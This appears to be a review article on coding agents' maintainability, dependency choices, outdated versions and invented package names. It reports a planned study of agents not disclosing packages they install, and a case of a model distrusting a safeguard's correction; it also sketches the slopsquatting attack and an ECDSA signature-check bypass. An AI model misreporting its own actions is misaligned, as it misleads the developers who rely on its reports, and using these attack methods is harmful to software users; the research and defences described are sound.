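| Comparison | Prediction if hidden breakage is the cause | Prediction if confusing design is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code passes earlier tests | Little or no gap, if the tests are thorough | The gap remains | No clear gap in SWE-Maintain; about 5 points in CodeThread |
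| Structural metrics of the earlier change | Little relation to later failure | Worse scores precede more failures | No clear relation in either study |
| Tokens used when both attempts succeed | About the same | More on the agent's own code | About 3% more in SWE-Maintain, which could be chance |
| Same behavior, messier code | Same success rate | Lower success rate | Same success rate, but more tokens |

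The last row comes from an experiment that varied only the code's design. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six codebases by having agents either degrade clean code or clean up messy code. The versions passed equivalent tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

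Pass rates were above 90%, so the tasks may have been too easy for design to affect success. Token use also varied greatly between runs, and the cleaner version used fewer tokens on only 16 of the 27 tasks meant to be sensitive to cleanliness. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which sells the analyzer they used to define clean code, so finding no effect on success was not in their employer's interest.

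Hidden breakage explains more of the evidence so far than confusing design does. The main difficulty for this explanation is CodeThread's gap, which remained even though the starting code had passed the existing tests. Faults that the tests didn't cover account for some of the gap. CodeThread also sends the agent straight back to the functions it rewrote, whereas only 61% of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain involve a file that an earlier developer patch had changed. But the cause of most CodeThread failures hasn't been established, and confusing design could have caused some of them.

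SWE-Maintain also does not rule out that the design of agent-written code makes later work slightly harder. Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved and tasks that could not be checked. On the remaining tasks, agents did 2.7 points better on their own intact code (interval −0.5 to +6.1) when success required passing the earlier tests as well as completing the new task. When only the new task counted, the estimated difference was −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6). Agents also tended to have intact code where the tasks were easier, so the result is weaker evidence about difficult work, where a poor design might matter more.

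One case partly supports both explanations. The task was to make Python 2 code in a schedule-reading library run under Python 3. The developer defined the missing Python 2 names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later commits added code that used the old names elsewhere in the file, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The agent's fix was too narrow, but developers who had the shared definitions wrote the later code. Someone working from the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names immediately.

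### Ten dependent changes

A small disadvantage can grow if each change depends on the previous ones. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing a change correctly on human code and a 90% chance on its own code. The first of ten changes starts from human code in either case.

- If a person's version replaces the agent's after every change, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
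- If the agent builds on its own work throughout, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90⁹, or about 37%.

A difference of 5 percentage points per step becomes 23 points over ten steps. If someone instead repairs each failure before the next change, the harm is much smaller, with the expected number of failures in ten changes rising from 0.5 to 0.95.

This calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but steps in real sequences do not. OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna solved 52%, 46% and 56% of the first, second and third tasks when building on its own code. If those results were independent, it would have finished about 13% of the sequences. It finished 24%, with all earlier tests still passing, because successes tend to cluster in the same projects. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a constant gap, while in SWE-Maintain the average drop in new tasks solved grew from 4.0 points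 on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

Results on longer sequences of tasks also suggest that errors accumulate. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, describes a "snowball effect" in one project, where early errors left agents with an increasingly unstable codebase. Gemini 3 Flash, working on each task independently, outscored GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 working continuously. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), scores on that benchmark fall from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous work. These scores do not distinguish broken behavior from poor design.

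### When the next developer is an agent

In both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, the developer who inherits the code is the same kind of agent that wrote it. An agent can search a long, repetitive file in seconds and may tolerate structure that would slow a person down. It may also trust a faulty function that a person would question, as in the unidiff case. So although poor design did not measurably hinder agents, it might still hinder people.

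The sequences are also short, with two steps in CodeThread and three in SWE-Maintain, so they may miss design problems that become serious only after many more changes. SlopCodeBench uses longer sequences but has no human-written versions of the same programs for comparison.

Human code may also have an unfair advantage because models have probably seen much of it in training. A model that remembers the golden patch can apply it directly to the human function but has to adapt it to a rewritten one. Pan and colleagues reply that human code should then also have an advantage over agent code that passes all earlier tests, and they found none. Their argument is weaker for CodeThread, which uses well-known benchmarks and did find a gap in code that passed. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which should leave fewer failures in the code that later tasks build on.

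### People extending AI-written code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest human equivalent, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Another 75 then each extended one of those solutions without AI.

In a study by Borg and colleagues, developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either, as measured by a metric from CodeScene, the lead author's employer.

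In the experiment, run in late 2024, participants mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none had an autonomous agent do the whole task. The first group also chose which of the assistant's suggestions to keep. The result is mildly reassuring about AI-assisted code, but it cannot rule out a substantial slowdown and provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote alone.

Other studies ask people to return to their own code after AI has written much of it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users met more of the requirements but understood their code much less well. When all the students then extended their games with only the chatbot, the two groups did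 about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users having better code to start from but understanding it less.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found a larger disadvantage in a repair task. Seventy-eight novices built a course-scheduling app, then lost access to AI and had 30 minutes to fix a bug the experimenter had inserted.

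| How they built the app | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 18 of 26 |
| With unrestricted AI | 6 of 26 |
| With AI, but only after explaining each piece of code | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups used the same model, and their apps passed similar shares of the tests (92% and 89%), so the difference between the groups probably comes from what the participants understood rather than from the quality of the code. The group without AI had finished less of the app, which may have made the bug easier to find.

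None of these experiments had experienced developers build on unfamiliar code that an agent wrote on its own. Patel and colleagues left this condition out of CodeThread because they would have had to recruit many developers, and they suggest testing it on a smaller set of tasks.

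## Whether to add a dependency at all

An agent can write a function or add a package that provides it. The project's developers have to maintain any function the agent writes. Outsiders do most of the maintenance on a package, but the developers have to keep trusting them. Engineers call this choice "build versus buy," although most packages are free.

### What each choice costs

A new package often brings others with it. For *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) installed 39 popular Python libraries and got 88 packages in total, including dependencies, with 1.46 million lines of Python and 128 maintainer accounts. Anyone who takes over one of those accounts may be able to put malicious code into every project that installs the next release. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes how an attacker did this in March 2026 to axios, a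 JavaScript library with about 83 million downloads a week.

Each package also needs updates and has a licence, and some licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the package to publish the program's source code.

Writing the function avoids all this but leaves the project without outside help in finding and fixing bugs. If dateutil mishandles a date, one of its many users will probably report it, and the fix arrives with an update. A bug in a private parser stays until it causes trouble for someone on the project.

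Ding and Stevens also tested how well replacements work. With the help of language models, they wrote 44 modules that use only Python's standard library. All 44 passed tests that compared their behavior with the original libraries, but results varied much more on tests that people had written and the models had not seen.

| Module | What it does | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | Reads a common format for settings | 67 of 67 |
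| dotenv | Loads settings from a file | 53 of 56 |
| markdown | Turns marked-up text into web pages | 80 of 110 |
| retry | Repeats an operation that failed | 7 of 36 |
| filelock | Stops two programs from changing a file at once | 0 of 13 |

The last two scored badly because their specifications allowed different parameter names or a different way of calling the code. A new project might use them as they are, but a project that already called the original library would have to change its own code.

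Nineteen of the modules ran more than twice as fast as the originals, often because they left out layers of features. Six were much slower because the originals use compiled code. Encryption in pure Python took 300 to 17,000 times as long as the library.

A small function with an exact specification is often worth writing instead of importing. A package is usually better when speed depends on compiled code or a mistake would create a security vulnerability.

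### The design of DepDec-Bench

DepDec-Bench, which Singla and colleagues proposed in January 2026, would test whether agents can tell these situations apart. It has four families of tasks.

| Family | Situation | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse available | The project already has a suitable package, as in the date-parsing example | Use that package |
| Justified add | Nothing in the project can do the job | Add an approved package |
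| Avoid unnecessary | A new package would work, but the standard library or existing code is enough | Add nothing |
| Policy-safe selection | The task requires changing a package's version | Choose a permitted version with no known security holes |

Each task has two tracks. The first includes the project's policy in the prompt, such as "No new dependencies." The second omits it, but the grader still applies it. An agent that does well only in the first track can follow a rule but would not make the same choice without being told. As with FrontierCode's unstated requirements, the second track is fair only if a competent engineer could infer the policy, and nobody could infer which packages a particular company has approved.

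The grader would run the tests and then report several other measures. An agent would get credit for reusing an existing package only if records of the test run show that the program loaded it, not just because the manifest lists it. It would lose points for adding a package when existing code or the standard library is enough. Other measures would cover approved and banned packages, known security holes, and how large an upgrade a project needs to replace a bad version.

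Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has the package. These pairs would expose an agent that always or never adds packages, because it would get one task in each pair wrong. The researchers plan to compare agents with simple rules such as "prefer what is already installed." If such a rule scored as well as the best agents, the benchmark would not be measuring much judgment.

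The benchmark is still a proposal. The paper gives two example tasks and the measures, but no scores for any agent. Its roadmap includes building the tasks, releasing the grading software and testing models.

### Why hand-written cryptography fails

In one example task, the agent has to repair the signature check for webhooks, which are messages that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a payment. The sender signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. The signatures use a method called ECDSA, which Python's standard library does not include, so the right patch calls an approved package, `cryptography`. Singla and colleagues would score a hand-written check as unsafe even if it passed the tests.

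The mathematics shows how this can happen. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). Let z be a number computed from the message, Q the sender's public key, and G a standard point on a curve, which has order n. The receiver does the following:

1. Check that r and s are both between 1 and n − 1.
2. Compute u₁ = z/s and u₂ = r/s, using arithmetic modulo n.
3. Compute the point u₁G + u₂Q.
4. Accept the signature if the point's x-coordinate equals r modulo n.

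If an agent leaves out step 1, ordinary tests still pass because the code accepts real signatures and rejects altered messages. But an attacker can send r = 0 and s = 0. A common way to compute 1/s returns 0 when s = 0 instead of an error, which makes u₁ and u₂ both 0. The result is a special point that many programs store with an x-coordinate of 0. This matches r, so such a program accepts the signature for any message.

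Java's standard library had this bug in versions 15 to 18, until Oracle fixed it in April 2022. Experts can make the mistake too, but one update fixed it for everyone who installed it. Someone would have to find and fix each hand-written copy separately.

A very similar task might need no package, because many webhooks use a different method, HMAC, which Python's standard library supports. An agent has to notice which method the sender uses before it can decide whether to add a package.

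Ong and Vikati found agents writing security code by hand. They had Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) each build the same web app six times. Claude Code always used a library for login tokens, while Codex wrote its own token code in two of the six sessions. One of Codex's versions compared signatures with Python's ordinary `==`, which can reveal through tiny timing differences how much of a forged signature is correct, though this is hard to exploit over a network. Ong and Vikati also criticize this version for ignoring the field that names the signing method, but code that always applies the same method would reject an unsigned token anyway.

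Security scanners reported nothing in any of the 12 sessions, and the 33 exploit tests did not cover timing. But using few packages did not always mean writing cryptography by hand. For passwords, Codex called sound standard library functions in all six sessions.

### How often agents add packages

Two studies of AIDev report different rates of agents adding packages because one measures additions as a share of pull requests and the other as a share of dependency changes. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that 29.5% of agents' pull requests import a library but only 1.3% add a new dependency. Singla and colleagues found that 45% of agents' dependency changes are additions.

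| | Twist and Zhang | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests | 26,760 | 33,596 |
| Coverage | Four languages | Seven package ecosystems |
| What the percentage counts | Pull requests | Individual changes to manifests |
| New dependencies found | 2,128 | About 24,000 |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't conflict. Perhaps few pull requests change the manifest, even though almost half of the changes to manifests are additions. The 29.5% also includes libraries that come with the language. About 22% of pull requests import an outside library, and most of those must be importing one that the project already had.

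The totals are harder to reconcile. If both counts were right for the pull requests they share, the roughly 6,800 other pull requests would have to average more than three new dependencies each, compared with 0.08 in Twist and Zhang's sample.

Twist and Zhang probably missed many added dependencies. They found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, although 38% of those pull requests imported outside libraries. Their program read only the lines that a pull request added. In a JavaScript manifest, only the heading above a line such as `"lodash": "~4.17.21"` shows that it is a dependency, and that heading is usually already in the file. The rate was similarly low for Go, whose manifests often group dependencies this way. It was higher for Python (2.8%) and C# (6.1%), where a single line usually identifies a dependency. These two rates are probably better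 guides than 1.3%.

Singla and colleagues may have counted some decisions several times. They treated every manifest change as a separate decision, so adding one package to ten manifests in the same repository would count as ten additions.

Even by their count, agents do not add more packages than people. Their figures work out to about 0.7 additions per agent pull request and 4.5 per human one. A few very large pull requests could dominate both averages, and the two groups may have had different tasks.

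The agents may have added few packages because installing them was difficult, rather than by choice. Twist and Zhang note that agents often have trouble installing packages. Codex wrote about two thirds of the agent pull requests in AIDev-pop, and it had no internet access during tasks when OpenAI launched it in May 2025. Neither study examined whether agents needed the packages they added, or whether they wrote code when they should have used a package.

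### Ignoring code that is already there

Agents that avoid new packages do not necessarily reuse the code they already have. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reuse a project's own functions, using 75 chains of five tasks. It ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 tasks.

Agents looked at 84% of the relevant repository functions on the first task but only 35% on the fifth. The prompt listed the functions they had written earlier and encouraged reuse. Agents nearly always read these functions, but the rate at which they called them fell from 84% to 69%. By the fifth task, 51% of the chains contained at least one reimplementation of existing code, while test pass rates barely changed.

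A language model wrote the reference solutions that determine which functions an agent should reuse, so some of the missed reuse may reflect a different but equally good design. The duplication figure is more convincing because it counts an existing function only if the agent's new code calls at least 80% of the functions used inside it, but doesn't call the existing function itself.

### More custom code from newer Claude models

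The research company Amplifying has given several Claude models the same requests to see whether they write their own code or use an existing tool. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code on four small starter projects with requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication." In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* added two newer models. The table shows how often each model wrote its own code, as a share of answers with an identifiable choice.

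| Model | All categories | Caching | Authentication | Email | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 52% | 32% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% | 50% | 15% | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% | 42% | 17% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% | 50% | 32% | 75% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% | 64% | 34% | 71% |

A cache keeps recent results so a program does not have to compute or fetch them again. Feature flags turn parts of an app on or off.

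Caching shows the clearest trend, but the sample is small. The figure for Fable 5 is 16 of 28 answers, which came from ten requests that Amplifying repeated three times each. Custom code for email and feature flags hardly increased between the oldest and newest models.

The overall rise in custom code is probably real. In the February study, Claude itself labeled the choices. Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers labeled as custom code and found that about 80% of the labels were correct. If that rate held for every model, the true shares would be about 9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 17% for Fable 5, which is still almost double.

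These percentages depend heavily on the questions, so they don't describe programming in general. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) used 12 mostly different categories and counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote the feature's code. By that measure, Opus 4.6 chose custom code 33% of the time, compared with 13.7% in the other set. Codex, with GPT-5.3, did so 28% of the time, so the habit is not unique to Claude.

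Fable 5 often gave a reason for building something itself instead of adding a dependency. In one project it wrote a small in-memory cache instead of using Redis, a separate program that stores data for other programs. It explained that the app ran as a single process and had no Redis, and that someone could swap Redis in later. It named Redis as the eventual replacement for all 16 of its custom caches. In another project it wrote its own login system because the hosted service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create." These explanations may not be what caused the choices, but an agent can't open an account that requires a person.

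Many of the alternatives in these studies are services like Supabase, not packages, so the results are only partly about dependencies. An agent can usually install a package without an account. There are also ways to add a cache without Redis or custom code. Opus 4.5, for example, picked the small Python package cachetools in 38% of its answers about caching in the Python project.

Amplifying sells tool makers measurements of how often coding agents choose their products, and advice on raising that number. It therefore benefits if vendors believe that agents decide which products succeed. In the Fable study, it calls custom code a "deferred sale," which is a marketing view of the results.

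### The pull of popular libraries

Older models, working without an agent, seemed too ready to use packages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it.

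The researchers prompted the models to use an external library, so the models had to pick one even when they could have done the task without it. The researchers found similar preferences when they varied this instruction. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so some of the extra uses of NumPy may have been reasonable.

The models also preferred established libraries to newer ones. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of answers and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9%. The libraries they recommended for a project often differed from the ones they used in their own code.

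Twist and Zhang found 3,988 different outside libraries in agents' pull requests, compared with 32–39 per model in the earlier study. Much of this variety probably comes from the repositories, because an agent that imports whatever a project already uses will use many different libraries across 1,832 projects. The total doesn't show what an agent would choose on its own.

Preferred tools also differ between models. In one of Amplifying's starter projects, Sonnet 4.5 chose the database tool Prisma 79% of the time and Opus 4.6 never did, preferring the newer Drizzle. Company ties may also affect the choice. Ong found that Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of answers about feature flags, while Claude never did. Claude chose Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of answers about JavaScript runtimes, compared with 13% for Codex. Ong points out that differences in training data or documentation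 could produce the same pattern without deliberate steering.

### Better judgment or worse

Fable 5's custom cache was a sensible choice for an app that runs as a single process. If the app later ran as four processes, each would have its own cache. An update handled by one process would clear only that process's cache, and the other three could serve old data until their copies expired. The model's note about Redis helps only if someone reads it before the app starts running as several processes.

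Amplifying found some signs that Fable 5 takes such facts into account. The model wrote its own email code in 60% of answers for a Python server that could send mail directly. For a Next.js project, whose usual hosting makes direct sending difficult, it chose an email service 86% of the time.

Authentication is more worrying. Fable 5 wrote its own login code in 64% of answers. In the React project, which had no server, its most common solution kept login data in the browser, where users can edit it. This may be fine for a demonstration but would be dangerous if the developer released the app without replacing the login code.

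Amplifying recorded what the models chose but did not test whether the choices were good. A better experiment would change one relevant fact at a time, such as the number of processes or whether the agent has a working account. It would test whether the agent changes its choice when the facts call for it, as good judgment requires, or repeats the same choice out of habit. The planned task pairs in DepDec-Bench vary only whether the package is already present.

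The experiment should also measure what happens later. Researchers could run a library's own tests on the code the agent wrote to replace it, then add a second process and measure how much work the change takes. If the custom code passed those tests and was easy to replace, the shift toward writing custom code would look like an improvement.

### A registered test of build versus buy

In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plan to vary the agent's instructions instead. They published their protocol in June 2026, before collecting data, so they cannot quietly change the hypotheses to suit the results. Claude Code and Codex will work on five projects: a web server, a file-sharing client, a command shell, a data store and a message broker. Each project has five stages in both Python and JavaScript, and every stage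 includes a function that the agent could either build or import. Using the standard library counts as building.

The main hypothesis of the nine is that a written preference for building or buying changes what agents do. Others concern whether a prohibition works better than a preference, whether lists of allowed or banned packages change the choice, and whether agents ask about packages when they need approval to act.

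Two hypotheses concern disclosure, since an agent can install a package without mentioning it in its reply. The protocol measures this in two ways:

- Coverage = packages used and disclosed / all packages used
- Precision = packages correctly disclosed / all packages disclosed

Suppose an agent uses bcrypt, PyJWT and requests, but reports using bcrypt, PyJWT and passlib. It reported two of the three packages it used, so coverage is 2/3, and it used two of the three packages it reported, so precision is also 2/3. A single wrong name in any session would support the hypothesis about inaccurate disclosure, so the measured rates will be more informative than whether the hypothesis is supported.

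Lulla and colleagues plan to run each condition once, unless an early check shows that results vary too much. The check repeats one project five times and requires all five runs to agree in at least 80% of cases. The design may well fail this check. In the February study, Ong and Vikati got the same tool from all three runs in 73% of cases overall and 47% of caching cases. Agreement on whether to build or buy should be easier to reach than agreement on a specific tool, but five runs have more chances to differ than three.

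The results will show how well agents follow instructions, but not whether they choose well without instructions, because the protocol does not define a right choice at each stage. The projects also resemble tutorials where people build a well-known system from scratch to learn how it works, which may push agents toward building rather than adding a dependency. Lulla and colleagues do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

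## Which package and version to trust

After an agent decides to use a package, it still has to choose which one and which version. It can pick a release with a publicly known security hole, an old release it remembers from training, or a package that does not exist. Tests rarely catch the first two mistakes, because an old or vulnerable release usually works.

### Versions with known holes

When someone finds a security hole in a package, its maintainers or a security database usually publish an advisory listing the affected versions and the first fixed one. To measure how often agents ignore these advisories, Singla and colleagues took each package version that a pull request in AIDev-pop added or updated and looked it up in the ecosyste.ms database. They counted only advisories disclosed before the pull request, so agents weren't faulted for holes that weren't yet public.

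| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with an already known hole | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a safe release available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known hole | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus introductions | −98 | +1,316 |

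The last row counts dependency changes, but a single version can have several vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues also count the vulnerabilities themselves, by severity. Across all severities, agents introduced 2,418 and fixed 1,439, while people introduced 1,309 and fixed 2,554. Agents look much worse by this count, with a balance of −979 against +1,245 for people.

However, this comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups were probably doing different work. The human pull requests contain about 9.6 dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for the agents'. A person who upgrades a whole manifest at once will fix many vulnerabilities because that is the purpose of the job, while an agent that adds a feature has little opportunity to fix any.

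Counting by pull request reverses part of the result: agents introduced about 2.8 vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests, and people about 10.0. People also made more fixes, about 29.8 per 100 pull requests compared with 2.5 for agents. People do more dependency work, which raises their rate per pull request. The rate per change avoids that problem but doesn't account for the purpose of the work. To determine which group chooses better, both would have to be given the same tasks.

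Another problem is that every manifest entry counts separately, so a single agent pull request that put one vulnerable package into 98 manifests would account for the entire negative balance. If all the changes were independent, the gap between 2.46% and 1.64% would be about eight standard errors, far too large for chance, but repeated entries are not independent. Singla and colleagues give no interval that allows for this.

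The row on major upgrades may be more informative than the headline rates. When agents chose a vulnerable version, fixing it required a major version upgrade almost three times as often as when people did. That suggests agents were choosing much older releases. Most of these pull requests came from Codex, which at first worked offline and so often could not have looked up a newer release.

### Versions recalled from training

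In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the age of the package versions that models recall. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, without tools, and asked for a version number next to each import. Each model's median choice was released 9 to 31 months before its knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, and the longest lag, with a median release date of June 2023.

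A likely cause is that years-old releases appear in far more tutorials and manifests than new ones. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the answers named version 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. About 11% of all version numbers matched no release. For example, several models wrote opencv-python 4.8.0, but that package uses four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

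Wang and colleagues also report that 37–56% of tasks, depending on the model, included a version with a known vulnerability. This range probably overstates how often the models chose a vulnerable version. The most common one, Django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across all ten models, although Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after most of the models' cutoffs. That seems inconsistent with the paper's report that the most widespread post-cutoff version was a NumPy release that only six models named. The analysis may have filled in the newest release wherever a model gave no version, then counted any vulnerabilities that researchers had since found in it.

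Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an external source reduced both known vulnerabilities and installation failures.

An agent with tools can look up a package's current version in the registry, the public server that stores an ecosystem's packages. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested how often agents do this. They took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems. For each package, they had a coding agent write a one-line request for a feature the package could provide, without mentioning dependencies. One request was for a Python project "that does heavy numerical array and matrix computations," and the expected package was NumPy.

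Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted the 60 tasks three times. Sharma and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package. They counted a dependency as stale if its declaration did not resolve to the latest release. When the latest version of requests was 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` was stale but `requests>=2.31.0` was not, because it allows the newer version.

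| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| **All** | **42 of 146 (29%)** | **54 of 139 (39%)** |
| **Without GitHub Actions** | **12 of 116 (10%)** | **24 of 109 (22%)** |

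GitHub Actions, which automates jobs such as testing a project, accounts for more than half of the stale runs. Both agents wrote references such as `actions/checkout@v4` from memory when the latest release was v7.0.1. The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the v4 tag normally moves to each new release of version 4, so a project that uses it still gets any fixes the maintainers make to that version.

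Maven explains the remaining difference between the agents. Without Maven and GitHub Actions, Opus was stale in 7% of runs and DeepSeek in 6%.

The low rates elsewhere come mostly from package-manager commands. If an agent runs `npm install react` without a version number, npm looks up the latest release in the registry, installs it and writes its version number into the manifest, so the model can't introduce an outdated one. The commands `cargo add`, `uv add` and `go get` with `@latest` work much the same way. The stale Cargo runs happened when agents typed a version into the manifest themselves.

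GitHub Actions has no such command, and for Maven the agents had to find a version number and type it in. Opus checked the Maven registry first in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Looking up the version did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search index that was out of date. In another run it saw that the latest release of a MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability."

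### Blocking the write

YUL is also the name of a tool that Sharma and colleagues built to stop stale versions before they reach the manifest. It uses a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case just before the agent writes a file or runs a command. The check works as follows:

1. The agent tries to save a manifest or to install a specific version of a package.
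2. YUL reads the declared dependencies and looks up each one in its registry.
3. If a declaration excludes the latest release, or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the action.
4. The agent receives an error message with the version to use, or a request to replace the nonexistent package.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too.

With the tool installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first wrote a stale version (93%), and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). Excluding GitHub Actions, the figures are 10 of 13 for Opus and 25 of 25 for DeepSeek.

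Two of the three failures with Opus involved a section of the Cargo manifest that YUL did not read. In the third, the agent kept an older version for compatibility. In both DeepSeek failures, the model treated the correction as unreliable. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and its reasoning in one run included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist" and the possibility that the message was an attack. Such doubts appeared in 11 DeepSeek runs, though the model usually accepted the correction in the end. They never appeared in the Opus runs, probably because Claude Code's instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

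Sharma and colleagues measured whether versions were old, but not whether they had known vulnerabilities. They rely on a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. However, the latest release of a package may have several known vulnerabilities while an older one has none.

### Packages that do not exist

Models also recommend packages that nobody has published. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In all, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

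Attackers can exploit the package names that models invent because PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package without prior review. An attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the invented names and publishes malicious code under one of them. When a model later suggests that name to someone else, the install command succeeds and runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack. Andrew Nesbitt popularized the term in April 2025.

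Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' experiment on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, the models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The one open model in the group did no worse than the rest, unlike the open models of 2024.

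Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct code as wrong. For example, a Python program that contains `import yaml` needs a package called PyYAML, so a grader that requires the two names to match would report an invented package. Churilov removed such cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries in November 2026.

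So far, attackers seem to have used few of these names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when a model generated them, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the other registrations may have been defensive. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries prevent some of these attacks by reserving or prohibiting names.

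Working agents may invent packages less often. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands invented packages at rates of about 1–3% in ordinary runs. These figures may not be comparable with Churilov's, and no one seems to have cleanly measured the rate for agents known to consult a registry yet.

Registry access should help, because trying to install a nonexistent package produces an error. YUL also blocks such packages. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a made-up Maven package without looking it up, YUL stopped the edit. Both safeguards fail once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. The agent would then have to consider other evidence, such as how old the package is, who publishes it and whether established projects use it.

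### When the latest release is the dangerous one

Always taking the latest release fixes known vulnerabilities quickly, but it also exposes a project to malicious releases of packages it already uses. In September 2025, an attacker stole a maintainer's login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages. They were online for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The malicious axios releases of March 2026 stayed online slightly longer, and Datadog Security Labs reports that they were discovered about three hours after publication.

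If the registry listed the malicious axios release as the latest during those three hours, a tool like YUL would have rejected the last clean version as stale and directed the agent to install the malicious one. An ordinary `npm install axios` would have fetched it too.

Many teams therefore use a cooldown, waiting a few days before accepting any new release. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had an attack window of less than a week. The package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun all added a cooldown setting between September 2025 and February 2026.

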